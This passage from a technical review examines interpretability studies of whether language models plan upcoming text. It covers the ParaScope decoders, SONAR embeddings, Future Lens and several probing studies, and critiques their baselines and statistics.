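| Assumed correlation within a prompt | Design effect | t against two revealed tokens | t against one revealed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.8 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

The advantage over one revealed token is distinguishable from noise even if all 50 texts from a prompt give identical scores. Nobody has reported how strongly scores from the same prompt are correlated, and if the correlation is above roughly 0.4, the advantage over two revealed tokens could be noise.

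A paired analysis might recover some of the lost precision. For each prompt, one would average the 50 distances in each condition and subtract one average from the other. The test would then use 20 differences, one per prompt. Miller gives the standard error of such a difference, where r is the correlation between the two conditions:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B)

If some topics are hard in both conditions, r is positive and the standard error shrinks. With ρ = 0.5 as before and r = 0.5 across prompts, t would rise from 1.7 to about 2.5, which would be significant with 20 prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which pairing made comparisons between models several times more powerful.

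However, r might not be positive here. A paragraph that starts with "It is" has no information about its topic in its first two tokens, but its boundary state might still carry the topic. If this were common, the two conditions would succeed on different prompts and pairing would help less. The original data would settle this, since the calculation needs only the 1,000 pairs of distances and the prompt each came from.

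### Before and after the boundary

Pochinkov and colleagues named the transfer method Continuation ParaScope in their 2025 follow-up, *ParaScopes*. On Llama 3.2 3B, the method did slightly worse than revealing five tokens. They also used it for the token-by-token test on Gemma 2 9B, where similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the boundary, 0.48 at the boundary and 0.65 after.

The spread around these averages was between 0.08 and 0.15. One pair of topics, a paragraph about blockchain followed by one about ancient Mayan architecture, also shows what happens to the first topic:

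| Similarity to | Before the boundary | At the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blockchain paragraph | 0.45–0.55 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.10–0.20 |
| The architecture paragraph | 0.05–0.15 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.70–0.80 |

Pochinkov and colleagues take the averages as moderate evidence that Gemma is fairly myopic, meaning that its activations mostly concern the paragraph it is currently writing.

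The scores before the boundary may be low simply because the method makes the model write whatever comes next. If the transferred activations come from the word "dust" in the middle of the cleaning paragraph, the model will probably continue writing about cleaning. Even if those activations also encode that the next paragraph is about monster trucks, the output would still start with cleaning and score low against the truck paragraph. One could test this by letting the model finish the first paragraph and scoring only what it writes after the next double newline. One could also train a probe to predict the second topic from mid-paragraph activations, since this doesn't depend on what the model writes first.

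Pochinkov's group got around part of the problem by replacing a token near the boundary with a double newline, running the model on the altered text, and transferring the activations from the inserted double newline. In the cleaning text, this might put a paragraph break in the middle of the last sentence. If the double newline itself makes the model bring in the next topic, the transferred text should be about that topic even though the first paragraph isn't finished.

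Inserting a double newline raised the similarity to the second paragraph before the true boundary and lowered it afterwards. Five tokens before the boundary, an inserted double newline gave an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary tokens before the boundary. Five tokens after the boundary, it gave 0.31, compared with 0.65 for ordinary tokens there.

The score at the true boundary was 0.62 in this experiment, but 0.48 at the same position in the token-by-token test. The difference is puzzling because replacing a double newline with a double newline changes nothing, and the paper doesn't explain it. The scores also varied a lot from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The researchers conclude that a double newline can sometimes trigger information about the next paragraph but doesn't generally do so.

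### Fetching the topic on demand

One explanation for these results is that the model looks up the topic when it needs it. In the middle of the cleaning paragraph, the next word hardly depends on trucks. At a double newline, the model has to predict how a new paragraph begins, and attention heads that locate the next item in the instructions would then give a high weight to "monster trucks". An early double newline would trigger the same lookup. Pochinkov and colleagues similarly describe the behaviour as a just-in-time updating of plans.

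This would also explain the lower score after the boundary. Once the truck paragraph has begun, another double newline may mean that the model has finished with trucks or has only written a heading, so the lookup would return something else. If the model instead formed a plan for the truck paragraph at the boundary and kept it available, a double newline five tokens later might carry that plan too. But the scores are hard to compare, since a text that continues from the middle of a paragraph will differ from one that starts at the beginning.

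Alternatively, the tokens of the cleaning paragraph may already encode the second topic in a form that doesn't affect the next few words. At the double newline, the model could then get the topic from those tokens instead of from the prompt. The transfer experiments can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the topic becomes visible at a double newline, wherever the newline is.

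A researcher could separate these possibilities by inserting the early double newline, preventing it from attending to the words "monster trucks" in the prompt, and transferring its activations as before. If the similarity fell to about 0.1, the model was probably taking the topic straight from the prompt. If it stayed near 0.45, the topic must have reached the double newline through other tokens. Neither of Pochinkov's papers includes this test.

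If the model does fetch the topic on demand, the boundary state is closer to a record of which instruction comes next than to a plan for the paragraph, and later tokens may not depend on it. Similarly, Ma and Rui found that in most of their models the coming rhyme depended on the last word of the previous line and hardly at all on the newline after it.

The experiments so far also can't show what happens when the prompt doesn't state the next topic, because every prompt specified an abrupt change to a named one. In an ordinary essay, the next paragraph often has to follow from an argument, and no phrase in the prompt gives its content. Pochinkov and colleagues suggested in 2024 that future work should use such texts, but noted that it would be hard to distinguish information represented at the start of the new paragraph from information retained from earlier sections.

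### Mixing layers from two runs

In the remaining experiment with this method, Pochinkov and colleagues tested the role of layer depth. They took the boundary states from two runs of the cleaning prompt, one where the next requested topic was polycystic kidney disease and one where it was monster trucks. They combined all layers up to some layer K from one run with all later layers from the other, and transferred each mixture into an empty prompt. They varied K across the network, in both directions, and measured whether the resulting text was closer to the kidney paragraph or the truck paragraph.

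Changing the first 25 of the 42 layers made little difference, shifting similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, with shifts of 0.15 to 0.25. The final layer produced another jump of about 0.1, which the researchers attribute to the first word. If the final layer comes from the truck run, the model will probably begin with a word suited to trucks, and the rest of the paragraph tends to follow from that word.

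The jump at the final layer gives a rough estimate of how large an effect the first word alone can have. It is about half the size of the effect in the middle layers, so a comparison that ignored it would overstate how much information the double-newline activations carry about the rest of the paragraph. For this reason, a transfer should leave out the final layer or force the same first word in every condition.

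The early layers may have a weak effect because the double newline has to get the topic through attention, whereas the words of an ordinary paragraph carry their topic from the start. In the 2024 paper, Gemma's attention outputs already became more similar within paragraphs, and less similar between them, over the first 18 layers. But the layer-mixing experiment shows at which layers later tokens can get the topic from the double newline, and the topic may have reached the double newline much earlier.

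The evidence comes from a single pair of very different topics, kidney disease and monster trucks. The layers that distinguish them may not be the ones that carry finer details, such as whether a truck paragraph covers engines or safety. The mixed states are also unnatural, because no text would produce a double newline with kidney activations at layer 25 and truck activations at layer 26. The model's response to this mismatch may not be good evidence of how it normally writes.

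Another difficulty is that the scoring hides how often the model uses the information. Single outputs were noisy, so the researchers generated 64 texts per condition and kept the best match to each reference. This is a reasonable test of whether the information is available at all. But if a mixture led to the truck paragraph only 5 per cent of the time, 64 samples would still have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent, chance of including at least one truck paragraph. A mixture that produced trucks in one text out of ten and kidneys in the other nine could therefore score well against both references.

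The token-by-token test also used 64 completions per position, and *ParaScopes* doesn't specify whether those scores are averages or best matches. If they are best matches, the 0.48 at the boundary reflects the closest texts Gemma wrote from the boundary state, and a typical text would be further from the original. Reporting both the mean and the best match, with the same selection applied to texts from an empty prompt, would show how much of each score comes from having 64 attempts.

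## Training a linear map to decode the whole paragraph

When a transferred boundary state produces text on the wrong subject, the state may have lacked the topic, or the model may have drifted away from it in the unfamiliar empty prompt, and it is hard to tell which. Pochinkov and colleagues also built a decoder, the text-autoencoder ParaScope, that doesn't rely on the model continuing from its own activations. A linear map, trained on 100,000 examples, converts a boundary state into a vector that represents a whole paragraph, and a separate network turns that vector into text.

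The training texts were more like ordinary documents than the two-topic texts in the transfer experiments were. Gemma 2 27B read passages from a collection of educational web pages and turned each into a writing request with a document type, a title, a vague list of topics and a length. Llama 3.2 3B then wrote the documents at a temperature of 0.3, producing about a million documents and ten million paragraphs.

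### A paragraph as 1,024 numbers

A text autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a text into one vector, and a decoder, which reconstructs the text from that vector. Pochinkov's group used SONAR (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023), which Meta trained mainly for translation between 200 languages. Its encoder is a 24-layer transformer that produces a vector for each token, then averages them into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. SONAR's decoder can attend only to this average, whereas the decoder of an ordinary translation model can attend to each token's vector.

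A SONAR embedding can hold much of the detail in a long sentence. In one example, SONAR encoded and decoded a long sentence about a professor of medicine in Halifax. The decoded sentence correctly gave his name, his university and the association he worked for, but it changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages".

Such small changes result from a choice Meta made in training the model. Duquenne and colleagues tried several training objectives. When they gave equal weight to translating a text and to copying it, the decoder reproduced texts almost exactly, scoring 94.6 on a scale where 100 is a perfect copy, but the vectors represented meaning poorly. In a test of finding a sentence's translation among close variants with altered names, numbers or causal relations, the nearest vector was the wrong one 65.7 per cent of the time. The version they released has an error rate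 of 15.2 per cent on this test, but scores only 41.7 for copying, averaged over all the languages. Two paragraphs with the same meaning therefore tend to have similar SONAR vectors even if their wording differs, which makes the vectors a reasonable target for a probe of content.

Pochinkov and colleagues measured how much SONAR itself loses by encoding the true paragraphs and decoding them again. The decoded paragraphs had an average embedding similarity of 0.94 to the originals, compared with 0.82 for regeneration. So if the complete decoder scores much lower than 0.94, the loss comes mostly from the predicted vector rather than SONAR.

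Duquenne and colleagues also warn that the decoder can use its own knowledge of language to fill in information missing from the vector. The transfer method has the same problem, because Llama or Gemma can supply the missing details.

### The size of the map

The decoder works in four steps:

1. Llama processes the document up to a double newline. The researchers save what the attention part and the MLP part of each of the last 12 layers add to the residual stream there.
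2. They normalise each of these numbers by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the first 10,000 documents.
3. The linear map predicts the SONAR vector of the paragraph that follows.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into text.

The normalisation in the second step keeps the few dimensions with very large values from dominating the fit. The map itself is

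v = W · x + b

where x is the list of normalised activations, v is the predicted SONAR vector, W is a table of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers per token in its residual stream, and 12 layers with two parts each give 24 outputs. So x has 24 × 3,072 = 73,728 entries, and W has 73,728 × 1,024, or about 75.5 million, weights.

This probe is large for its training data, although linear probes are usually thought too simple to find patterns that aren't plainly there. Each of the 1,024 predicted numbers has its own 73,728 weights, so 100,000 paragraphs supply only about 1.4 examples per weight. With so few, a linear fit can memorise much of its training set, though a low learning rate and a limit of ten passes through the data probably reduced this. *ParaScopes* doesn't describe how the data were split between training and testing. The split would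 matter if paragraphs from the same document appeared in both, because the map could then learn the subjects of particular documents.

The project's blog post gives a different size for the map, 61,440 inputs, which corresponds to 20 outputs of 3,072 numbers. But it also names layers 16 to 27, which would make 24 outputs, and elsewhere says that the map used the first half of the network. The paper's figures agree with layers 16 to 27, but only the code that produced the published scores could confirm this. The choice of layers makes some difference because the last layers contain the next-word prediction, so a map that uses them can learn how the paragraph is likely to open more directly than one that uses only the first half.

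Pochinkov's group also trained a version with two hidden layers of 8,192 units each, which can detect nonlinear patterns. It did no better. On one embedding model, its average similarity to the originals was 0.50, compared with 0.51 for the linear map. Using a linear map therefore doesn't seem to have limited the scores, at least with this much training data.

### Comparison with the transfer method

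Pochinkov and colleagues compared both decoders with the same baselines. They used GPT-4o-mini to grade how well each text matched the original in subject and detail, and a Qwen3 embedding model to measure cosine similarity. A dash means the paper shows the value only in a chart.

| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | At least minimal shared detail | At least moderate shared detail |
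|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Transfer | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| Ten revealed tokens | – | 51% | – | – |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |
| Original through SONAR | 0.94 | – | – | – |

The map was much better than the transfer at finding the subject, but it almost never recovered more than minimal detail. The transfer often missed the subject but produced moderately detailed matches five times as often as the map.

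One of the paper's five randomly chosen examples shows the difference well. The original paragraph describes a poetry conference:

| | Original | Linear map and SONAR | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 2015 CDI Poetry Conference | CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019 | A conference with placeholders for its year and field |
| Place | Toronto, Canada | Cologne, Germany | A placeholder |
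| People | Margaret Atwood and two others | No names | A placeholder |

The map decoded the kind of event and its subject correctly and came close to the name, but it got the year and the city wrong. The name was probably in the prompt's title or an earlier paragraph, and part of it probably reached the double newline. The transferred text is a fluent template that would fit a report on any conference, and nothing in it suggests poetry.

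In another example, the original begins "Understanding your migraine triggers" and the map's version begins "Understanding your migraine disorders". The transferred text also starts with "Understanding", but continues with the importance of sleep. The boundary state here must have held enough information for a trained map to recover the topic of migraines, even though Llama didn't write about them when given only that state.

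### Why the map finds subjects but not details

The way the map learns probably accounts for part of this pattern. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted vector and the true one. Suppose that after a certain boundary state the model writes about engines half the time, with SONAR vector e, and about safety rules the other half, with vector s. The expected error of a prediction v is

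½ · |v − e|² + ½ · |v − s|²

which is smallest at v = (e + s) / 2. The best prediction lies halfway between the two paragraphs and may not be the vector of any sensible text. The features that both paragraphs share, such as being about monster trucks, survive the averaging. The points on which they differ partly cancel out.

With the transfer method, the model samples one word at a time instead of averaging in this way, so the text has to settle on either engines or safety and can then add details about that topic. Sometimes the topic is the same as in the original run, and sometimes it is completely different. This would explain both the method's higher rate of detailed matches and its larger number of complete misses.

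A predicted vector also has to be close to a real one for SONAR to decode it well. In the comments under *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a post that explains why the project chose SONAR, its author describes a small test that added random noise to SONAR vectors. The decoded text began to break down once the noise was about half as long as the vector. In 1,024 dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to the original vector, so the cosine similarity between the noisy and original vectors at that point is 1 / √(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89.

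The map's predictions were probably much less accurate than that. The project's blog post gives a loss of 0.784 on new paragraphs for its version of the map. If the researchers scaled each number in the target to a variance of 1, always guessing the average vector would score 1, so the map removed only about 22 per cent of that error. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SONAR vectors may have a large part in common that even a poor prediction gets right. But they are consistent with the quality of the output. The post also reports that the judge rated 53 per cent of the transferred texts as mostly coherent or better, compared with only 1.9 per cent of the map's texts.

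The map's 3 per cent for moderate detail is therefore weak evidence that the boundary state lacks details. Some may be present but lost in the averaging, or when SONAR tries to decode a blurred vector. A researcher could avoid the second problem by comparing vectors directly instead of decoding them into text. This would involve ranking the true SONAR vectors of, say, 100 candidate paragraphs by their distance from each predicted vector, and recording how often the right one came first. If some candidates came from the same document, the test would also show whether the map can distinguish the next paragraph from others on the same topic.

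### What "equal to five tokens" means

Pochinkov and colleagues summarise the two decoders as comparable to revealing about five tokens of the coming paragraph. They get this number by comparing the average similarity of text decoded from the boundary state with that of the baseline that reveals five tokens. The comparison does not support the claim that the boundary state encodes Llama's next five tokens, or that Llama plans five tokens ahead.

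The boundary state is computed with the whole document so far in context, while the baseline has no access to that text. Five tokens may also reveal little about the topic. Another of the original paragraphs in the paper begins "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy". If each word and the comma is one token, the first five tokens are "In conclusion, the concept", which don't show that the text is about meritocracy. The first five tokens of the migraine paragraph almost certainly do reveal its topic.

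Suppose, as an invented example, that the first five tokens reveal the topic in 40 per cent of paragraphs. The baseline's texts have a similarity of 0.74 to the original in those cases and 0.34 in the rest, so its average is

0.4 × 0.74 + 0.6 × 0.34 = 0.50

If a boundary state holds only the document's topic, and texts decoded from it always score 0.50, the two methods tie even though the state contains nothing about the next five tokens or about how this paragraph differs from the previous one.

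In an article about migraines, nearly every paragraph is about migraines, so a map could score well on subject match just by decoding what the document has been about so far. This is less of a problem for the two-topic prompts, where the subject changes at the boundary. The researchers didn't test a predictor given only the preceding text, so the comparison can't show how much the activations add beyond that text.

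The number of revealed tokens the map is equivalent to also depends on the measure, so a single figure hides that the map is good at matching the subject and very poor at recovering moderate detail. Its 76 per cent on subject match is well above the 51 per cent for ten revealed tokens, but its 3 per cent on moderate detail is far below the 17 per cent for five. The map comes out near five tokens only on cosine similarity and minimal detail.

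The baselines and the decoders may also have been scored on different paragraphs. Pochinkov's group left out examples where the revealed tokens would make up more than half of the text, so a paragraph needs at least 10 tokens to be included in the five-token baseline and 20 for the ten-token one. This excludes short headings from the baselines, but the group doesn't say whether the decoders' averages exclude them too. A heading such as "Expected outcomes:", which the transfer produced in one of the five examples, has few details to match.

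### The metric and the judge

Lee and colleagues found that embedding models tend to give extra weight to a text's opening. This gives the revealed-token baselines an advantage on cosine similarity, because their texts open with the true paragraph's exact words. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tests for this bias toward openings without altering any documents. It sorts questions by where the answer appears in a passage, then tests whether a retrieval system can find the right passage.

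OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85 out of 100 when the answer began within the first 100 characters and 71 when it began after the first 500. An embedding model built on Qwen2 fell from 85 to 78. Simple keyword search rose from 77 to 79, so the questions with late answers weren't just harder. The bias toward early text varies between models, and NV-embed-v2 lost only about two points.

The study didn't test either of the embedding models in *ParaScopes*, and matching a short question to a passage is a different task from comparing two paragraphs. But if the Qwen3 model has a similar bias, it would favour five revealed tokens over the map, and the map's small lead in similarity would understate its advantage. The same bias would also exaggerate both decoders' advantage over the empty prompt, because they can get the opening right for reasons unrelated to the rest of the paragraph. For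 the meritocracy paragraph, the transferred text starts with "In conclusion, the concept of", as the original does, but then discusses nothingness. The map's text starts with "In the final analysis" and turns into a confused passage about humanity and accountability.

Pochinkov and colleagues also report two other automatic measures. One is all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model from the 2024 experiment, and the other is BLEURT, which a separate group trained to score how well a text matches a reference:

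| Measure | Linear map and SONAR | Transfer | Five revealed tokens | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| BLEURT | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.396 | 0.619 |

The methods rank in the same order on every measure, but the map's lead over five revealed tokens is 0.05, 0.07 or less than 0.01, depending on the measure. The result that the map finds more than the transfer is more stable, at least for the general content these measures capture.

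Using a judge avoids squeezing a paragraph into one vector, but the judge's grades also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o-mini first wrote brief reasoning and then chose a level from a written scale. The 76 per cent for subject match counts every text at level 2 or above, and level 2 requires only a related field, such as history for archaeology. A paragraph on the same subject gets level 3, and one with the identical focus gets level 4. Much of the 76 per cent could therefore come from texts that are only in a related field.

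The baselines give some reason to trust the judge on broad subjects. It rated only 4 per cent of texts from the empty prompt as related, and it accepted 99 per cent of regenerated paragraphs. It's less clear how it treats the map's garbled output. A text that repeats "migraine symptoms" in every clause has an obvious subject, and a judge may grade it well even if it makes no particular point. The researchers report no comparison with human grades, which would be most useful for texts of this kind.

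### Decoding an outline of the whole document

Pochinkov and colleagues also applied the method to whole documents. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each document as an outline of four or five short points, and encoded the outline as a vector with SONAR. They then trained a linear map of the same design to predict that vector from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the newline after the prompt, before it had written any of the document. GPT-4o-mini compared the decoded outlines with the originals.

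The decoded outline had at least a moderate subject match in 54 per cent of cases and at least a minor one in 61 per cent. Only 24 per cent of outlines shared at least minimal detail with the original, which the scale defines as something like a single common concept. The paragraph decoder reached that level for 57 per cent of paragraphs, although the definition of minimal detail differs slightly between the two scales.

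Most of the decoded examples are poor. The decoder turned an outline about the costs of student loans into a list about "1st Grade School Expenditure" that repeats "Increased Expenditure" more than ten times. It turned another, about the extinct human species Homo floresiensis, into an outline about small dinosaurs. It did better with migratory birds, producing several points about Pacific waterfowl, their habitats and conservation, but it missed which species had increased or declined.

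Pochinkov's group conclude that a model of this size either doesn't plan at the scale of an outline or doesn't represent the plan in a form that a linear map can decode. They lean towards the first explanation because in the token-by-token transfer tests, the next topic became visible only at the paragraph break. But those tests used Gemma 2 9B and covered a second paragraph, not a document's outline.

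Some of the missing details may also have been lost in SONAR itself. Meta trained it mainly on sentences and their translations, and an outline with numbered points and subpoints is an unusual input. *ParaScopes* measures this loss for paragraphs by encoding and decoding the originals, but reports no such check for outlines. It does compare the decoded outlines with ones that Gemma 3 27B wrote from the full text, but this shows roughly how far two good outlines of the same document can differ, not how much detail SONAR loses.

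The dinosaurs are another reason to doubt the decoder. Each prompt gave a title and a rough list of topics, so the general subject was probably available in the text just before the newline. If the map often failed to recover even that, its failure to recover the order of five points is weak evidence that Llama had not worked one out.

### Probes for genre

Predicting a text's category, instead of the full text, is a simpler way to study content above the level of single words. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tried this with genre in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*. They had Mistral 7B, an open model, respond to 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo divided the responses into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each one as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People then checked the labels.

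The researchers ran each chunk through Mistral, averaged the activations in each layer over the whole chunk and trained simple classifiers on the averages. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines what share of a genre's chunks the classifier finds with how often its labels for that genre are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier reached 0.98 on these texts and 0.71 on a collection of web pages with eight overlapping categories, such as news reports, opinion and personal blogs.

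These results sometimes bear on planning only by analogy, because the classifier reads activations from text the model has already received in full. A probe would have to read the boundary state before a paragraph to predict the genre of that coming paragraph. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues leave this to future work.

They did include a useful control, a copy of Mistral with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about genre, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, and curly brackets alone may be enough to identify code. The trained network's activations gave better scores. *Modelling Trajectories: Interim Results*, a post by the same team, is more cautious than the paper. It calls the gap between the two networks surprisingly small and concludes that the probes seem to rely more on spurious correlations than on meaningful features.

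The same post describes an early attempt to predict text that the model hadn't yet written. The team took 100 tokens from a large collection of text and had Mistral write 20 more. From the activations on the first 100 tokens, they tried to predict either the activation at the last new token or a summary of the activations over all the new ones. They used several kinds of predictor, from small networks to fine-tuned language models, but the predictions hardly changed from one input to another, as one would expect if the predictors had learned little more than the average answer. A second attempt used sentence embeddings instead of activations, and its predictions matched the targets only weakly.

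The later ParaScope map did much better at a longer range, but its setup differed in several ways. It read activations at a natural break instead of an arbitrary point, it predicted whole paragraphs, and Llama had written all of its documents from prompts that stated the topic. Any of these differences could make the upcoming text easier to predict, and the last would help even a predictor without access to the activations.

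## How far ahead activations predict: later tokens, reasoning steps and response properties

The ParaScope decoders give one score for a whole paragraph, so they can't show whether the boundary state contains more information about the first sentence than the last. Other researchers have measured how far ahead a decoder can predict from activations. Their results range from a couple of tokens to an entire response, depending mostly on what they tried to predict.

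### Two to four tokens ahead

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much the activations of one token at one layer contain about tokens beyond the next one. They knew of no earlier work that focused on this. Their model was GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". By the last layer, the activations at "in" must favour "New", because that is the next token. The researchers wanted to know whether they also contain "York" and "City", and tried four decoders:

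1. A linear map from the activations to a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. A linear map from the activations to the final-layer activations at a later position, which GPT-J's own output matrix then turns into a prediction.
3. A transfer into a fixed, unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". It resembles Pochinkov's transfer method but overwrites only one layer.
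4. The same transfer into a learned prompt. Instead of words, this prompt consists of ten vectors, which the researchers train so that GPT-J's predictions match the original ones as closely as possible.

They tested the decoders on 1,000 positions in text from GPT-J's training data. At the layer where the learned prompt did best, it correctly predicted the token two places ahead ("York" in the example) more than 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the linear maps. A bigram model, which predicts only from how often each token follows another, scored 20.1 per cent.

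Pal and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's later layers can extract information that a linear map can't. But the learned prompt also has an advantage because, in the paper's formulas, the patched run receives the real tokens between the activations and the target. For example, it gets "New" before predicting "York". Comparing it with the bigram model roughly corrects for this, because that model also predicts from the token just before the target. The paper has no such baseline for three or four tokens ahead, where the patched run receives two or three real tokens.

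This may be why accuracy fell so slowly with distance. For names of several tokens, the learned prompt was right 44 per cent of the time two tokens ahead, 42 per cent three ahead and 37 per cent four ahead. These figures are similar to or slightly below those for text in general, so the result doesn't depend on familiar names like "New York City". The result could still be a by-product of predicting the next word, since whatever makes "New" likely also makes "York" likely.

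Middle-layer activations predicted later tokens most accurately, while last-layer activations were best for predicting the next token. This is another reason to probe the middle layers for paragraph content.

The figures probably overstate how accurately later tokens could be predicted from a boundary token, because the first word of a paragraph is often an uncertain choice. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Their learned prompt was right 95 per cent of the time when the model's confidence was above 90 per cent, but only 26 per cent of the time when it was below 30 per cent.

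### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A model about to write "a" or "an" needs some idea of the sound that follows. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) used this dependence to test three models with one to three billion parameters. They trained a Future Lens-style linear map on activations from just before the article to predict the word after it.

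In the late layers, the map's top five predictions included the right word about 90 per cent of the time. The rate was much lower for randomly chosen tokens. In both conditions, the researchers kept only cases where the model's own top predictions matched the text, so the 90 per cent applies to words that were easy for the model to predict.

Kim and Lee then looked for a direction in the token embeddings that separates words by their first sound. A classifier trained on regular words such as "banana" and "apple" also classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, such as "hour" and "university", so it wasn't relying on spelling alone. They used the linear map in reverse to find the matching direction in the activations before the article, and set the activations along it to the average value for the opposite article. In the best layers, this changed the model's choice of article in roughly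 84 to 90 per cent of cases.

The result is consistent with the model forecasting the next word and choosing the article to suit it. But the map may instead have learned to link the model's preference for "an" with vowel sounds, because "an" nearly always comes before a vowel sound in the map's training examples. The reversed map would then lead back to that preference, and changing the preference would change the article even if the model had not forecast a particular word. Kim and Lee say that their analysis gives only a limited account of the mechanism and doesn't identify the exact computations.

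### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict general properties of a response instead of its exact words. They took the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small nonlinear networks as probes. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each in a base version and a version tuned for chat, on six properties:

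| Property | What the probe predicts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | Number of steps in a maths solution | – |
| Story character | Which of four kinds of animal the story features | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Which of five options the model picks after an explanation | 20% |
| Answer confidence | Whether the model's answer is correct | 50% |
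| Factual consistency | Whether the model's verdict on a claim matches the truth | 50% |

"Answer confidence" is a slightly misleading name, since the probe predicts correctness. Dong and colleagues asked for an explanation before each multiple-choice answer so that the first token wouldn't reveal the answer.

On the four properties with categories, the probes beat random guessing in both versions of the models. For the two numerical properties, the researchers measured how well the predicted order of the responses matched the real one, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For Qwen2-7B, the rank correlations were:

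| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length, chat version | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Length, base version | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning steps, chat version | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning steps, base version | 0.84 | 0.66 |

In the second column, the probe was trained on one collection of prompts and tested on predicting responses to another. The lower scores suggest that it partly learned features specific to the first collection, though much of what it learned carried over.

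Probes can therefore decode some information about the end of a response before the model writes the first word. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because the probes may have picked up features of the prompt that a reader could also see. A request for an essay will get a longer response than a request for a one-line definition, a maths problem with many quantities usually takes more steps, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer. The model also used greedy decoding for every response, so the prompt determined all six properties. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging over several samples, or training probes to predict probabilities, but leave both for later work.

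They also tested how well probes predict response length and story character in ten chat models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Within each family, probes did better on larger models, but size didn't predict scores across families. The researchers conclude that larger models plan better. Larger models may instead follow instructions about length and content more consistently, which would make their responses easier to predict from any source, including the prompt.

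Dong and colleagues applied the probes at evenly spaced points in the response to see how the information changes as a model writes. They tested story character and answer confidence, and for stories they stopped before the animal appeared. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global outline followed by a more local phase, and then a recovery as the context fills in. However, they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt. If the model represents the same animal differently in mid-sentence, accuracy would dip even if the information were still there. Training new probes at each point would show whether this explains the dip.

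Finally, Dong and colleagues asked each model, in separate runs, to predict how many tokens its answer would take or which animal it would choose. The base models did about as badly as random guessing or worse, and the chat models were only slightly better. The probes did far better, and they conclude that models represent more about their coming responses than they can report. The comparison favours the probes, though, because each was trained on many prompts paired with the model's actual responses, and the models had no comparable training.

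### Reasoning step by step

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, the number of reasoning steps was among the more predictable properties. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, which covered 12 tasks. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks, which they expected to plan as well as such a model could. For each layer, they trained small networks to read the activations at any point in the chain of thought and predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning or the final answer.

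In one task, called parity, the models go through a sequence digit by digit to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. After they had counted the second-last digit, the networks' probability for the right answer was still 0.51 in both models, about chance. After the last digit, it rose to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the smaller model.

The whole sequence is in the prompt, so the right answer is fixed before the model starts. With one digit left, the model would only have to combine its running count with a digit it can already attend to. Assuming the small networks would have detected the result if it were present, the models didn't do even this step in advance. Similarly, in a task about whether two points lie on the same loop of a graph, the answer became decodable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

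For questions that depend more on knowledge, such as those in MMLU, the networks could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. These early predictions were less accurate than Qwen3-32B's answers when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore regard them as a vague impression of the answer, not the result of reasoning the model has already done internally.

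Even a rough early prediction can be useful. When an early prediction was very confident, the researchers had the model answer without reasoning first. With the stricter of two settings, Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning for 16.2 per cent of questions in a commonsense test and 12.4 per cent in MMLU, but never for parity. Average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues could predict exact tokens only a short way ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the real token was among the five most likely. In the specially trained model, accuracy was above 50 per cent for the next two tokens and generally declined after that. It stayed high for longer in parity and the loop task, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. In parity, the model writes out each digit followed by a running count, which made the form of its reasoning predictable several tokens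 ahead, but the answer could not be predicted until the end.

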